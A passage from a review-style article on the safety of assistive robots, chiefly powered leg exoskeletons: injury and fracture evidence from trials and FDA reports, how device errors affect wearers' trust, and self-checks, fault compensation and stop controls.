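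Less force can seriously injure a wearer whose bones are fragile. People who use wheelchairs put less weight on their legs, which contributes to severe bone loss, as Bass, Morin and colleagues explain in *Incidental bilateral calcaneal fractures following overground walking with a wearable robotic exoskeleton*. Walking might reduce the loss, but the first steps load bones that are still weak. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant had fractures in both heels after two introductory sessions and one training session. The researchers could not be sure of the cause but suggested fragile bone and the force of the heel striking the ground.

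Paralysis can also remove the pain that would normally make a person stop. A spinal cord injury may interrupt the nerve pathways from the legs to the brain as well as those that carry commands to the muscles, so the wearer may not feel a cuff pressing into the skin or a bone beginning to break. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* notes that users with paralysed legs typically cannot perceive or report pain or discomfort there. Mahon, Nolan and colleagues (2024) describe a 54-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury who fractured both tibias (shinbones) while using an exoskeleton. The first session ended after about 15 minutes because both knees had swollen severely. Pain would probably have made someone with normal feeling stop sooner.

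Loss of sensation varies from person to person, and someone with an incomplete injury may still feel a good deal. But a wearer needs sensation from the leg to notice a push that comes 30 milliseconds late. Without it, the wearer may have to rely on the movement of the trunk, on sight or on a therapist's warning.

### Injuries that followed a wrong action

In an early trial of the Ekso exoskeleton, seven people with spinal cord injuries trained for six days while attached to an overhead tether. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* (Louie, Eng and Lam, 2015) reports that two participants fell three times in total because of "mechanical programming errors". A third fell more than ten times because of malfunctioning crutches. The tether caught the falls, so the trial doesn't show what the same errors would have done to someone walking without one.

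*Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* appears to describe the same small trial as the other review, but gives a different number of falls caused by the exoskeleton's software. It reports that two people fell as they were starting to walk with crutches, and that only the third fell because of a programming error, while standing up from a chair.

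*Description of two fractures during the use of a powered exoskeleton* reports on a 47-year-old woman with a complete spinal cord injury whose exoskeleton shut down without warning. The shutdown probably broke her left tibia by pushing her joints out of line with the robot's. An exoskeleton's failure to act can therefore do much more harm to a person with paralysis than it did to the healthy walkers in Wu and colleagues' study, who simply lifted the leg higher.

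The best record of how often such failures cause harm comes from a trial of the ABLE exoskeleton, which has motors at the knees. Wright, Herzog and colleagues followed 24 people with spinal cord injuries through 242 supervised sessions (*Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, 2023). They recorded 16 device deficiencies, about one every 15 sessions. One was a user error, two were mechanical and the other 13 involved the exoskeleton's software or its phone app. Two led to an adverse event, meaning any harm or unwanted symptom during a study. In one case, the exoskeleton lost its connection to the app, and staff had to help the participant sit down with straight legs. This caused pain behind the knee that the participant rated 8 out of 10, though it went away when the exoskeleton came off.

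The other 14 deficiencies caused no recorded harm. A trained therapist was present at every session, so the same software might have caused more harm at home.

### Injuries while the device worked as designed

Wright and colleagues attributed eight adverse events to the device: five skin lesions and three cases of pain. Six of the eight did not follow any device deficiency. Most of the lesions were mild pressure injuries where the frame touched the body, and they healed after staff adjusted the fit or added padding. One participant with a history of pressure injuries developed two worse ones at the base of the spine and had to stop training for eight weeks. No one fell or broke a bone.

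The largest trial also found little evidence of injury from wrong movements. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 78 veterans to have a ReWalk exoskeleton at home for four months in addition to their wheelchair, and 83 to use only their wheelchair. Of the eleven fractures during the study, nine were unrelated to the exoskeleton and came from wheelchair falls, transfers between seats and other activities. The other two were heel fractures that occurred without a fall or a blow while participants were first standing and stepping in the device.

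X-rays suggested that both heels might already have been broken. Spungen and colleagues then added foot X-rays to the screening, and no further exoskeleton-related fractures occurred. Serious adverse events of all kinds affected 12 of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group (15.4%) and 14 of the 83 in the wheelchair group (16.9%).

This is reassuring for carefully selected users, but not for everyone who might want an exoskeleton. The trial screened 424 veterans and excluded 210, including 64 with too much bone loss and 21 with a history of fractures. It also required a trained companion, and participants used the exoskeleton for only 86 minutes a week on average. Dividing two fractures by 161 participants would not give an exact risk either, because both groups, and some of the people who were later excluded, had tried the exoskeleton before the random assignment.

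A fracture can also occur during ordinary use without a known incident. The second patient in *Description of two fractures during the use of a powered exoskeleton* was a 39-year-old man whose right tibia broke near the ankle without any specific event beforehand. A device that detected every wrong movement would probably not have helped him, but bone scans and a slower introduction to standing might have.

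In *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting*, Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues (2026) studied people with injuries to the neck or upper chest, who often have poor control of their trunk and blood pressure. They found one minor adverse event and no fractures in 546 sessions with 33 patients at three French centres. A man with a history of low blood pressure on standing became dizzy and tired after three sessions in a row, and stopped training. The study relied on routine clinical records, so it may have missed unrecorded mild injuries. Wandercraft sponsored it.

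Arm devices seem less dangerous. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies with 1,121 participants and found that studies of wearable devices for the arm and hand rarely reported serious events. More often, users had tired muscles, mild pain or red skin. However, some participants wore activity monitors such as an Apple Watch, which cannot move a limb.

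An exoskeleton can injure its user even if it always moves as the user wants. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) concerns two complaints that the exoskeleton's battery pack had caught fire while charging. FDA attributed the problem to the device's design.

### Why there is no reliable injury rate

FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database lists 17 reports of adverse events or malfunctions for powered leg exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025, including six each in 2024 and 2025. Six of the reports are coded "bone fracture", two "limb fracture" and one "hip fracture". A report can have several codes, so between six and nine reports involve a fracture.

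The codes for what the device did are less informative. Seven of the 17 reports identify no problem with the device or its use, and four contain too little information. In one report the device tipped over, and in another it was unstable. None of the codes means "moved when the user did not want it to", so the database cannot be used to count the injuries that followed a counter-intended action. Older records have the same gap. FDA data republished by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) include a ReWalk recall that began in 2017 after complaints of an injury to the tibia and fibula, the two bones of the lower leg. The stated reason for the recall doesn't include how the exoskeleton had moved.

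A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of users, sessions or hours of wear, and FDA's report counts come without one. The battery recall record lists 350 ReWalk units in commerce, but the 17 reports cover exoskeletons from several makers, and a device may go unused for most of the year. The numerator is uncertain too, because a report exists only if someone notices an injury, connects it to the exoskeleton and files the report. Massardi and colleagues point out that skin injuries can appear days after a session. Makers are legally required to report some incidents, but they cannot report those they never hear about.

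Clinical trials give a better count of how many people used the devices, but they often don't report injuries. Five of the 15 studies that Louie and colleagues reviewed did not report whether any adverse events had occurred. The *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons* found information about adverse events in only 36 of 87 studies. Bessler and colleagues selected studies that mentioned adverse events, but the reports were too incomplete to narrow the number of people affected beyond a range of 79 to 124.

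The rules for counting events also make a large difference. Wright and colleagues attributed an event to the device only if they rated it "related". They rated another 11 skin problems, mostly redness that faded the same day, as "probably" related. Including these would raise the total from 8 events to 19, or from 3.3 to 7.9 per 100 sessions. A reviewer could also easily count one patient twice, because the heel fractures that Bass and colleagues describe appear to be those of the participant in *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton*.

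Small studies cannot rule out a rare injury, however carefully researchers report it. If each user has a probability *p* of a fracture during a study, the chance that none of *n* users has one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The locomotor training study cites an earlier estimate that 3.4% of exoskeleton users have a fracture. If that were the true risk for the 33 Atalante patients, the chance of seeing no fractures would be 0.966³³, or about 32%. That chance would fall below 5% only if the risk exceeded 8.7%. The Atalante study is therefore compatible with a risk close to zero or well above the earlier estimate.

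Lifeward, the ReWalk's maker, has published lower fracture figures over time. Its *ReWalk Important Safety Information* says that limb fractures occur in less than 4% of users. According to BriefGlance's *Lifeward's ReWalk Exoskeleton Shows Zero Fractures in German Users Since 2018*, the company told a 2026 conference that the share of users with fractures worldwide had fallen from 3% to 0.3% between 2020 and 2025, with none among 97 German users since 2018. By the same calculation as before, no fractures among 97 people is compatible with a risk of up to about 3%. Better screening may well have reduced fractures, as it seems to have done in the veterans' trial, but the company's figures also depend on how many injuries it learned about. *FDA Warns Wearable Exoskeleton Manufacturer Over Post-Market Surveillance Failures* (Brennan, 2016) reported that by early 2016 the FDA had warned the company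 for failing to carry out required safety studies of the ReWalk after it went on sale.

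## How errors change the user's trust

After an exoskeleton has made a few wrong movements, its wearer may keep walking differently even when the device works again. Lost trust is one possible reason. Stirling and colleagues, following earlier research on automation, define trust as the attitude that a device will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, such as putting full weight on a leg or letting go of a rail. People may rely on a robot even though they distrust it, because they have no other way to reach the bathroom, or leave an exoskeleton they trust in the cupboard because it is heavy.

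Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the device is in a given situation. A child trusts an exoskeleton too much if, after walking safely in it at a clinic, they climb a playground ladder in it, sure that it will work there too. *Trust and pediatric exoskeletons*, a survey of 78 clinicians by Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues, found that most expected children to try walking, running and climbing in such a device. A wearer trusts an exoskeleton too little if they still expect errors when it now works properly, and keep stiffening a leg against it, spending effort that the device was meant to save.

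### Trust in a robot that one wears

Someone watching a robot arm can decide after each action whether to let it continue, but the wearer of an exoskeleton has no time to do so because the motor is already moving the leg. Wearers may also lose trust in a device because of small errors that they can feel but an onlooker would miss.

Different types of worn device also raise different concerns. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of extra robotic limbs worn on the body, identifies physical safety as the main concern with exoskeletons. Prostheses and extra limbs move independently of the user's own limbs, so users may also worry about being hit or about movements they cannot predict.

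### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Stirling and colleagues recommend specific questions, such as how far the wearer trusts the exoskeleton to activate at the right time, because designers can then learn from a low score what to change. But people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that questionnaires may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust.

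Behaviour is harder to fake. A wearer who distrusts an exoskeleton may tense the muscles that oppose the motor, push against the frame or lift the hip higher than necessary, and sensors can record all of these. But the same movements also have other causes. Stirling and colleagues note that a person's coordination with an exoskeleton can improve or worsen while trust stays the same.

Physiological signals such as EEG can be recorded continuously without interrupting the person. In de Visser, Beatty and colleagues' *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), 19 people watched computer algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed. About 0.3 seconds after a wrong answer, one part of the EEG response was stronger if the algorithm was right 90% of the time (6.3 microvolts) than if it was right 60% of the time (3.6 microvolts). It was also stronger in people who reported more trust. The response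 probably reflects surprise, which is greater when a person expected the algorithm to be right. Its drawback as a measure of trust is that it appears only after the algorithm makes an error.

*Multimodal Fusion for Trust Assessment in Lower-Limb Rehabilitation* (Zheng, Han and Li, 2025) compared all three kinds of measure. The 21 participants, aged 60 to 85 with impaired mobility, were recruited from nursing homes and used a cane, a walker, stairs and a handrail. Two raters scored trust in videos from signs such as hesitation and how often participants checked or adjusted the device. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.40 with these behaviour scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked people identically. An EEG score, based on the balance between two brain rhythms, reached 0.55. A combination of questionnaire and EEG, which the researchers had trained to match the behaviour scores, reached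 0.59.

Individual cases show how each measure can mislead. One participant called the exercises "very easy", while both the EEG and the video suggested low trust. Another had a high EEG score but moved cautiously. Zheng and colleagues suspect that forehead muscle activity had distorted the recording, and the participant blamed the slow movement on poor leg control. Because the raters' scale treated caution and failed tasks as signs of low trust, weak legs could look like distrust. This is a serious problem for research with disabled users, especially when behaviour is the standard for judging the other measures.

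### Walking in an exoskeleton that makes errors

The most detailed evidence on repeated errors in a worn device comes from Wu and Stirling's *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics, Task Performance* (2023). It followed up the earlier experiment by Wu, Baum and colleagues, in which walkers coped well when their ankle exoskeletons missed about 2% of pushes. The new study raised the error rate to as much as 10%. Its 22 participants had an average age of 25. None had a disability, according to DeLacey's *Even robots make mistakes*, a University of Michigan article about the research.

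Participants walked on a treadmill at 1.2 metres per second and aimed one heel at the centre of a 32-centimetre target on each stride. They practised for 15 minutes with an exoskeleton that made no errors, then completed ten trials, two at each error rate of 0%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%. Eleven people started at 0%, worked up to 10% and came back down, while the other eleven did the reverse. Most trials lasted 300 strides, but those with 2% errors lasted 600 to include enough errors to analyse.

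With each error, the motor gave no push for one stride. The push returned at 50% of its normal strength on the next stride, 80% on the one after and 100% from the third. At a 10% error rate, up to 30% of strides had less than a full push. Even the controller with a 2% error rate missed a push about once a minute.

#### Steps and accuracy

Step length and width hardly changed, except in the group that started at 10%, whose steps grew 15% longer during their first trial at 2%. Wu and Stirling suggest that these participants may have been learning to trust the exoskeleton again as it improved.

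Accuracy was worse than in the earlier study. Ten of the 22 participants averaged more than 16 centimetres from the centre of the target in at least one trial, which put them outside it. Twenty drifted noticeably further from the centre during at least one trial. Their steps stayed the same length, so they had probably slipped back along the treadmill.

Wu and Stirling suggest that experience with poor controllers had damaged trust and coordination. However, participants were no more accurate at a 0% error rate. When they first encountered each error rate, four of the 22 missed the target on average and 13 drifted noticeably at 0%, while three missed and 11 drifted at 10%. Fatigue or difficulty keeping up with the treadmill could explain much of this.

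#### What participants thought of the exoskeleton

After each trial, participants rated the exoskeleton from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These were the averages:

| Error rate | Predictable | Supports my actions | Would use again | My own stepping accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.93 | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.81 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 3.64 | 3.23 | 3.66 |
| 5% | 2.66 | 3.43 | 2.82 | 3.45 |
| 7% | 2.64 | 3.57 | 2.82 | 3.41 |
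| 10% | 2.53 | 3.33 | 2.14 | 3.37 |

Wu and Stirling emphasise that ratings of predictability and willingness to use the controller again fell below the middle of the scale between error rates of 2% and 5%. But the largest drop in predictability, 0.77 points, came between 0% and 2%. A few errors were enough to make the exoskeleton seem unpredictable, and doubling the error rate from 5% to 10% lowered the rating by only another 0.13 points.

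Perceived support fell much less, perhaps because participants could still feel the motor pushing on most strides. None of these questions were directly about trust, so any conclusion about trust depends on treating predictability and support as parts of it.

#### Five ways of walking

A second analysis of the same people, Wu and Stirling's *Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms* (2024), looked at how they walked when the exoskeleton was working normally. The researchers left out every stride with a missing push. For each leg in each trial, they combined joint angles, stepping accuracy and the activity of seven muscles into a list of 114 numbers. After compressing these lists, they used a standard clustering method, which puts similar lists into the same group. It produced five groups:

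- In the group that Wu and Stirling call fluent, participants hit the target with little change in movement or muscle activity from the end of practice.
- Another group also changed little overall but missed the target.
- A third lifted the hip more, using extra hip muscle activity.
- A fourth bent the knee and extended the ankle more, with much more muscle activity while the leg swung forward.
- A fifth extended the ankle more and worked the calf muscles harder.

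People in the last three groups hit the target but spent extra effort.

The order of the trials strongly affected how people walked. In their first trial, only two of the eleven people who started without errors walked non-fluently on at least one leg, compared with ten of the eleven who started with a 10% error rate. Ten people in the second group still used the extra hip or ankle movement when they later reached controllers with few or no errors. Over the whole experiment, walking was fluent in 54% of the usable recordings from the group that started without errors and 28% of those from the other group.

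Individuals also differed within the same group, which a group average would hide. Of the eleven who started without errors, six kept walking fluently on one or both legs throughout. They said they had concentrated on the target and tried to work with the exoskeleton whatever its error rate. Three others began to compensate when errors became more frequent, and kept compensating after errors became rare again.

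Wu and Stirling suggest that people may have kept compensating because they had stopped trusting the exoskeleton, or because their nervous systems had learned a new way of walking that took time to unlearn. The second explanation doesn't require distrust. Wu and Stirling cite another study of the same exoskeleton in which some people kept the stepping pattern they had learned even after five minutes with the motor off.

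The questionnaires only partly support the distrust explanation. Participants rated the exoskeleton as less supportive when they walked in the fourth way (3.06) than when they walked fluently (3.51). But they rated it as slightly more supportive in the other two effortful ways of walking (3.78 and 3.71) than in fluent walking. People can evidently adjust their walking to prepare for errors and still report feeling supported.

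Wu and Stirling recommend keeping errors below 5 to 7% of strides and letting people get used to an exoskeleton in easy conditions before they experience errors. The second recommendation has stronger support, because the two groups experienced the same error rates in different orders and walked differently as a result. The 5 to 7% threshold applies to a missing push in healthy young adults, and Wu and Stirling expect the tolerable rate to be lower for errors that affect stability.

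### Betting on a robot after it fails

That study included only one kind of error, missing pushes. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds, using online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. The analysis included 326 people aged 18 to 78.

Each participant started with $10. Before each of three videos, they bet $2 on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. Switching from a bet on the robot with confidence 3 to a bet on the coin with confidence 2 was therefore a drop of 5 points, from +3 to −2. The first video showed a failure, a failure followed by a success, or just a success. The next two always showed successes.

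The table gives the average change in score after the first video:

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle but failed to grip it (a slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze (a lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug (a mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin (a mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin (a mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 |

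A success with no failure raised the score by 1.31. Viewers seem to have been more forgiving when the robot smoothly did the wrong thing than when it fumbled or froze. Of the viewers who saw the flask go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. But the evidence for differences among the five failures is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the probability of seeing differences this large by chance was 6.8%, just above the usual 5% limit.

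The evidence for recovery is stronger. When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, scores did not differ detectably from those after a success alone. After two more successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had seen only a failure in the first video still had lower scores on average (3.88 against 4.58). But they had also seen one fewer success, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the failure itself had a lasting effect.

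The experiment is useful for comparing failures because participants had money at stake and everyone assigned to a given failure saw it happen in exactly the same way. The results suggest that people judge a robot's physical skill separately from its understanding of the task.

Wearers could lose more trust when a device moves the wrong way than when it freezes, the opposite of how the video viewers reacted. An orthosis that smoothly straightens an arm its wearer wanted to bend has made the kind of mistake that viewers forgave most easily, but the wearer feels the arm go the wrong way, perhaps while holding a hot drink. Freezing, which viewers punished heavily, might be the safest response for the same orthosis, though not for a leg exoskeleton in mid-step. Viewers of a video can't feel the robot, stop it or be hurt by it. Their bets also measure whether they expect the robot to succeed,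 which is different from being willing to let it hold their arm.

### Repeated errors and attempts at repair

Recovery of trust after a single failure is weak evidence of how users will respond to a device that fails every day. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes. The study had 240 participants, according to *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023). After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. Researchers call such attempts to restore trust "trust repair".

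The experiment measured three parts of trustworthiness: ability (whether the robot can do the job), integrity (whether it sticks to acceptable principles) and benevolence (whether it seems to mean well). After three mistakes, none of the four responses (apologies, explanations, promises and denials) had fully restored ability, integrity or overall trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore benevolence, about equally well. Denials worked worst throughout.

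In the experiment, words did not fully repair trust after three mistakes. Robert concludes that this supports the saying "three strikes and you're out", which goes somewhat too far because the experiment does not show that a long period of good work would also fail to repair trust. Counter-intended actions might also damage a different part of trust. In an earlier paper, Esterwood and Robert (2022) list a robot acting in direct conflict with a person's desires as a possible violation of benevolence, a kind of violation that research on human-robot interaction had not explicitly examined. If an exoskeleton pulls against its wearer, the wearer may feel that it is opposing them as well as performing badly.

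Newer work also finds that verbal repair has limits. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, reports that people became less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. Optimistic participants accepted a single error and hardly cared about apologies, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct itself. The study recommends that a robot ask for confirmation or switch to a safer mode after repeated errors. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews other experiments and notes that trust falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

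After an error, a promise to do better is a poor choice for most assistive robots. A decoder that is right 99% of the time will be wrong again, probably the same day, so the robot may soon break its promise. An explanation can be more useful if the user can tell from it when to expect the next error. Unlike an apology, "The electrode under your forearm is loose" gives the user something to fix and a reason to be careful until it is fixed.

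Good performance may affect trust more than any of these. When de Visser and colleagues credited some algorithms to top programmers and others to poor ones, the descriptions affected trust only at first. After watching each algorithm once, participants rated the algorithms by how often they were right. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with a wearable gripper, trust also recovered once the gripper stopped making errors. But walkers in Wu and Stirling's study kept compensating, which suggests that reliance may return more slowly than good opinions do.

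### Should a safe device be as trusted as possible?

More trust can make a device more useful, because people who trust it are more likely to use it and less likely to resist its movements. But trust can also make the remaining errors more dangerous, because a wearer who expects no errors has less reason to watch the device, hold on to a rail or brace for a wrong movement.

The best amount of bracing depends on how often errors happen and how much it helps. Let *p* be the probability of an error on each stride, *B* the harm an error does to a braced wearer, *U* the harm it does to an unprepared one and *c* the cost in effort of bracing for one stride. Bracing costs *c* + *p* × *B* per stride on average, and relaxing costs *p* × *U*. Relaxing is better when

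*p* < *c* / (*U* − *B*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* = 0.05, *B* = 1 and *U* = 20. The wearer should relax only if errors occur on fewer than about 0.26% of strides, or one in 380. A wearer who relaxes when errors occur on 1% of strides has an average loss of 0.20 per stride, compared with 0.15 for a wearer who braces when errors occur on 10% of strides. A more reliable exoskeleton can therefore do more harm if its wearer's trust grows faster than its reliability.

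For a milder error, with *U* at 2 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 5%. This may be why relaxed walking suited the participants in Wu and Stirling's study, where an error meant only a missing push and no one had to stop a leg from moving the wrong way. Makers who want calibrated trust therefore need to tell users what the errors are like and where they tend to happen, as well as how rare they are.

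Bracing doesn't always reduce harm. A stiff limb may take more force from a motor that keeps pushing, and the extra muscle activity could trigger a movement in a device controlled by EMG. People with complete paralysis of the legs cannot brace them. For them, caution means choosing a safe place to walk, keeping hold of the crutches and having a trained companion close by.

The evidence that people trust automation too much is stronger for automation in general than for exoskeletons. De Visser and colleagues describe earlier research in which people followed automated advice without necessarily checking it. In a survey by Borenstein and colleagues, parents of disabled children were less concerned than clinicians about exoskeleton use outside the clinic. The researchers interpret this as higher trust, but that trust need not be excessive, since parents may know better than clinicians what their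 child will try. They also acknowledge that a survey may give only a limited picture of how people will behave.

### Evidence from disabled users

Almost none of this evidence shows how trust changes when an assistive robot makes errors while helping a disabled person. None of the 22 exoskeleton walkers had a disability. Violette and colleagues report the age and gender of their 326 participants but not whether any were disabled. *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton* tested ten healthy people. The older people studied by Zheng and colleagues had impaired mobility but used canes, walkers and handrails instead of robots. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) comes closer to daily care, with feeding and bathing robots that made deliberate errors, but it compares participants by age, not by whether they need this kind of help.

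Robot studies that include disabled users have mostly measured satisfaction or comfort. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a robot fed eight people with motor impairments. They rated their comfort at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for their usual way of being fed. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the only failure occurred when a participant pressed the stop button by accident. The study therefore doesn't show how participants would have felt after an error by the robot, such as hitting their teeth with the spoon.

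In *User-centered design of a personal-use exoskeleton*, ten people with spinal cord injuries tried the ABLE exoskeleton, and eight of them placed safety among the most important features. They gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.9 out of 5. In *Exoskeleton home and community use in people with complete spinal cord injury*, one participant recorded a fall and a device error. Neither caused health complications, but the error put the exoskeleton out of use for three days. The study's satisfaction questionnaire also covered features such as weight and ease of use, so its overall score cannot show whether that participant relied on the exoskeleton less afterwards.

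## Device self-checks, stop controls and correction by the user

An assistive robot can sometimes detect an error before its user feels it, because its sensors measure angle, speed and force many times a second. The simplest check compares each measurement with a fixed limit. A knee exoskeleton can stop its motor if the knee straightens beyond its normal range, bends too fast or is subjected to more torque than a stiff leg can safely take. The caregiving robot in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) makes an emergency stop if the force measured while feeding someone exceeds a preset limit. However, limits must allow every normal movement, so this kind of check cannot detect smaller errors.

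Comparing sensors can reveal some of those smaller errors. Two sensors on the same joint should give the same angle, so if one reads 20 degrees and the other 35, at least one is wrong. The software needs a third sensor or a model of the machine to work out which. With a model, it can also compare the measured movement with what it predicted. If the motor's current should have turned a joint by 10 degrees and the joint has turned by only 2, something is blocking the joint or a part has failed.

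### A knee exoskeleton that corrects for a weak spring

The exoskeleton in *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton* uses such a model to correct for a fault while the wearer keeps walking. A spring connects its motor to the knee joint. The motor turns a little ahead of the joint, which loads the spring, and the spring applies torque to the leg. If α is the angle by which the motor leads the joint, and *k* is the stiffness of a simple spring, then

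torque = *k* × α.

The controller calculates the lead needed to produce the torque it should deliver, adds this to the measured knee angle and drives the motor to the resulting angle. The real spring's torque isn't proportional to the lead, so the software finds the required lead by repeated approximation. The motor then moves as if a second spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target angle. This spring pulls harder the further the motor is from the target, and the shock absorber keeps the motor from overshooting.

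Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spring gives 0.6 newton-metres per degree and the leg needs 9 newton-metres, so the motor must lead by 15 degrees. If wear reduces the stiffness to 0.45, the same lead produces only 6.75 newton-metres. A controller that has the new stiffness value can increase the lead to 20 degrees and deliver 9 newton-metres again.

The software finds the new value with a Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. The filter estimates the spring's pretension, which is how far the spring is already stretched when the motor and joint are in line. It calculates the torque the spring should produce with this pretension and compares this with the measured torque. If the measured torque is lower, the filter lowers its estimate.

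The researchers simulated faults by using a small motor to slacken the spring from its normal pretension of 4 millimetres to 3, 2 or 1. A deformed spring or a stretched cable would have a similar effect. Ten healthy people with an average age of 27 walked on a treadmill at 0.58 metres per second, a slow stroll. The exoskeleton helped straighten the knee early in each step, helped bend it later with half as much torque, and gave no help while the leg swung forward. Participants had chosen a level of help that was noticeable but comfortable, averaging 0.13 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, or about 9 newton-metres for a participant of average weight.

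In each comparison, participants walked for 30 seconds with the normal spring, paused for 10 seconds, and walked for another 30 seconds with one of the three faults. The controller either used the correct pretension or kept using the original value. Participants rated whether support, stiffness and comfort had decreased, stayed the same or increased, and answered separate questions about trust.

Without compensation, perceived support fell as the fault grew. Participants rated support clearly lower for the two larger faults without compensation than with it. The smallest fault made no detectable difference with or without compensation, so it was probably close to the limit of what people can feel. When the faults were compensated, support ratings did not differ detectably between the three.

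Compensation also kept perceived stiffness closer to normal, though the difference was statistically clear only for the middle fault. The slackest spring may have felt soft even when the torque was right, because it resisted the leg less during the swing. In a test with one experienced user, when the exoskeleton was meant to give no help, it applied an average unwanted torque of 0.10 newton-metres at the lowest pretension and 0.30 at the normal one.

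The researchers found no significant effect on comfort or on three measures of trust (confidence, security and dependability). With ten people and half a minute per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The faults were also mild for the wearer, because they made the help weaker and a healthy person can walk without any.

The experiment is better evidence of whether people notice a compensated fault than of how quickly software can find one. The researchers restarted the filter after each change and gave it the expected pretension as its starting value. The filter would not have this information if a spring broke in the middle of a walk.

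The method can also misidentify the fault, because this filter attributes every shortfall in torque to the spring. If the torque measurement were 25% too low, the software would infer a weak spring and increase the motor's lead, and a simple spring would then deliver about a third too much torque. Compensation can also hide wear, since the wearer feels no change until the motor can no longer turn far or fast enough to make up the difference. Software that compensates for a fault should therefore record the fault and alert someone that the device needs repair.

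### Movements that pass every check

None of these checks would stop an elbow orthosis from bending an arm that its wearer wants to straighten. The angle stays within its range, the sensor readings agree and the motor follows its command. Comparing measured with predicted motion doesn't help, because the prediction comes from the same wrong command. The device would need other evidence of what the wearer wanted, but it often has only the decoder's estimate, which caused the error.

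An orthosis can sometimes detect a possible error from the decoder's probabilities or the wearer's resistance. If the decoder gives "bend" a probability of 0.55 and "straighten" 0.45, the software can hold the arm still and wait for a clearer signal, though this slows the response. But a decoder can also assign a high probability to the wrong movement. A wearer who pushes against the motor produces a force that the orthosis can measure, but so does a muscle spasm, a stiff joint or a heavy shopping bag, and people whose arms are paralysed cannot push back.

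### Stop buttons and what happens after a stop

A stop button can work even when the device hasn't detected its own error, but the user must notice the error, reach the button and press it. If that takes 0.7 seconds and an orthosis is bending the elbow at 60 degrees per second, the elbow bends another 42 degrees in that time. A stop button can therefore interrupt a long movement, but it does little about a sudden one.

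In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, the stop button fills the whole browser window whenever the robot moves, so people with limited hand control can stop the current action by clicking anywhere. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak, operated the interface with a head tracker and a one-button mouse. Other participants used a tablet. One woman with numb fingers had trouble with the touchscreen and wanted physical buttons, while another, whose hands were weak, preferred the touchscreen.

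A button this easy to press is also easy to press by mistake, as happened in the robot's one failed feeding. An accidental press during a meal means the user misses one spoonful, but on a leg exoskeleton it could be dangerous. The right size for a button therefore depends partly on what the device does when it stops.

A stopped device can hold its position, go limp or return to a safe posture. Clicking on the feeding robot's screen makes the arm return to where the current action began, with the spoon level so that the food stays on. The user or a caregiver can also press a separate button to cut power to the motors. Springs balance the weight of the arms, so they don't drop quickly onto the person below, and someone can push them aside by hand.

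*Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a utensil holder that protects the user without software or electricity. The holder breaks at a slot when the force becomes too great. In drop tests, a 3D-printed version with a slot 1 millimetre deep broke at the target of 65 newtons, about the weight of 6.5 kilograms. Different dimensions would lower the limit for a user who is more sensitive to pain. The holder limits how hard the robot pushes on the mouth or teeth, but it can't prevent a collision.

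Each way of stopping can also do harm. An elbow orthosis that goes limp may drop an arm holding a hot drink, and one that straightens the arm would pour the drink out. Holding still is less likely to spill the drink, but if the orthosis has just pressed the arm against the edge of a table, it would keep the arm pinned there. The brain-controlled exoskeleton of Mitra and colleagues avoided dropping the arm by withdrawing its help with the reach while still carrying the arm's weight.

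#### Cutting the power in mid-step

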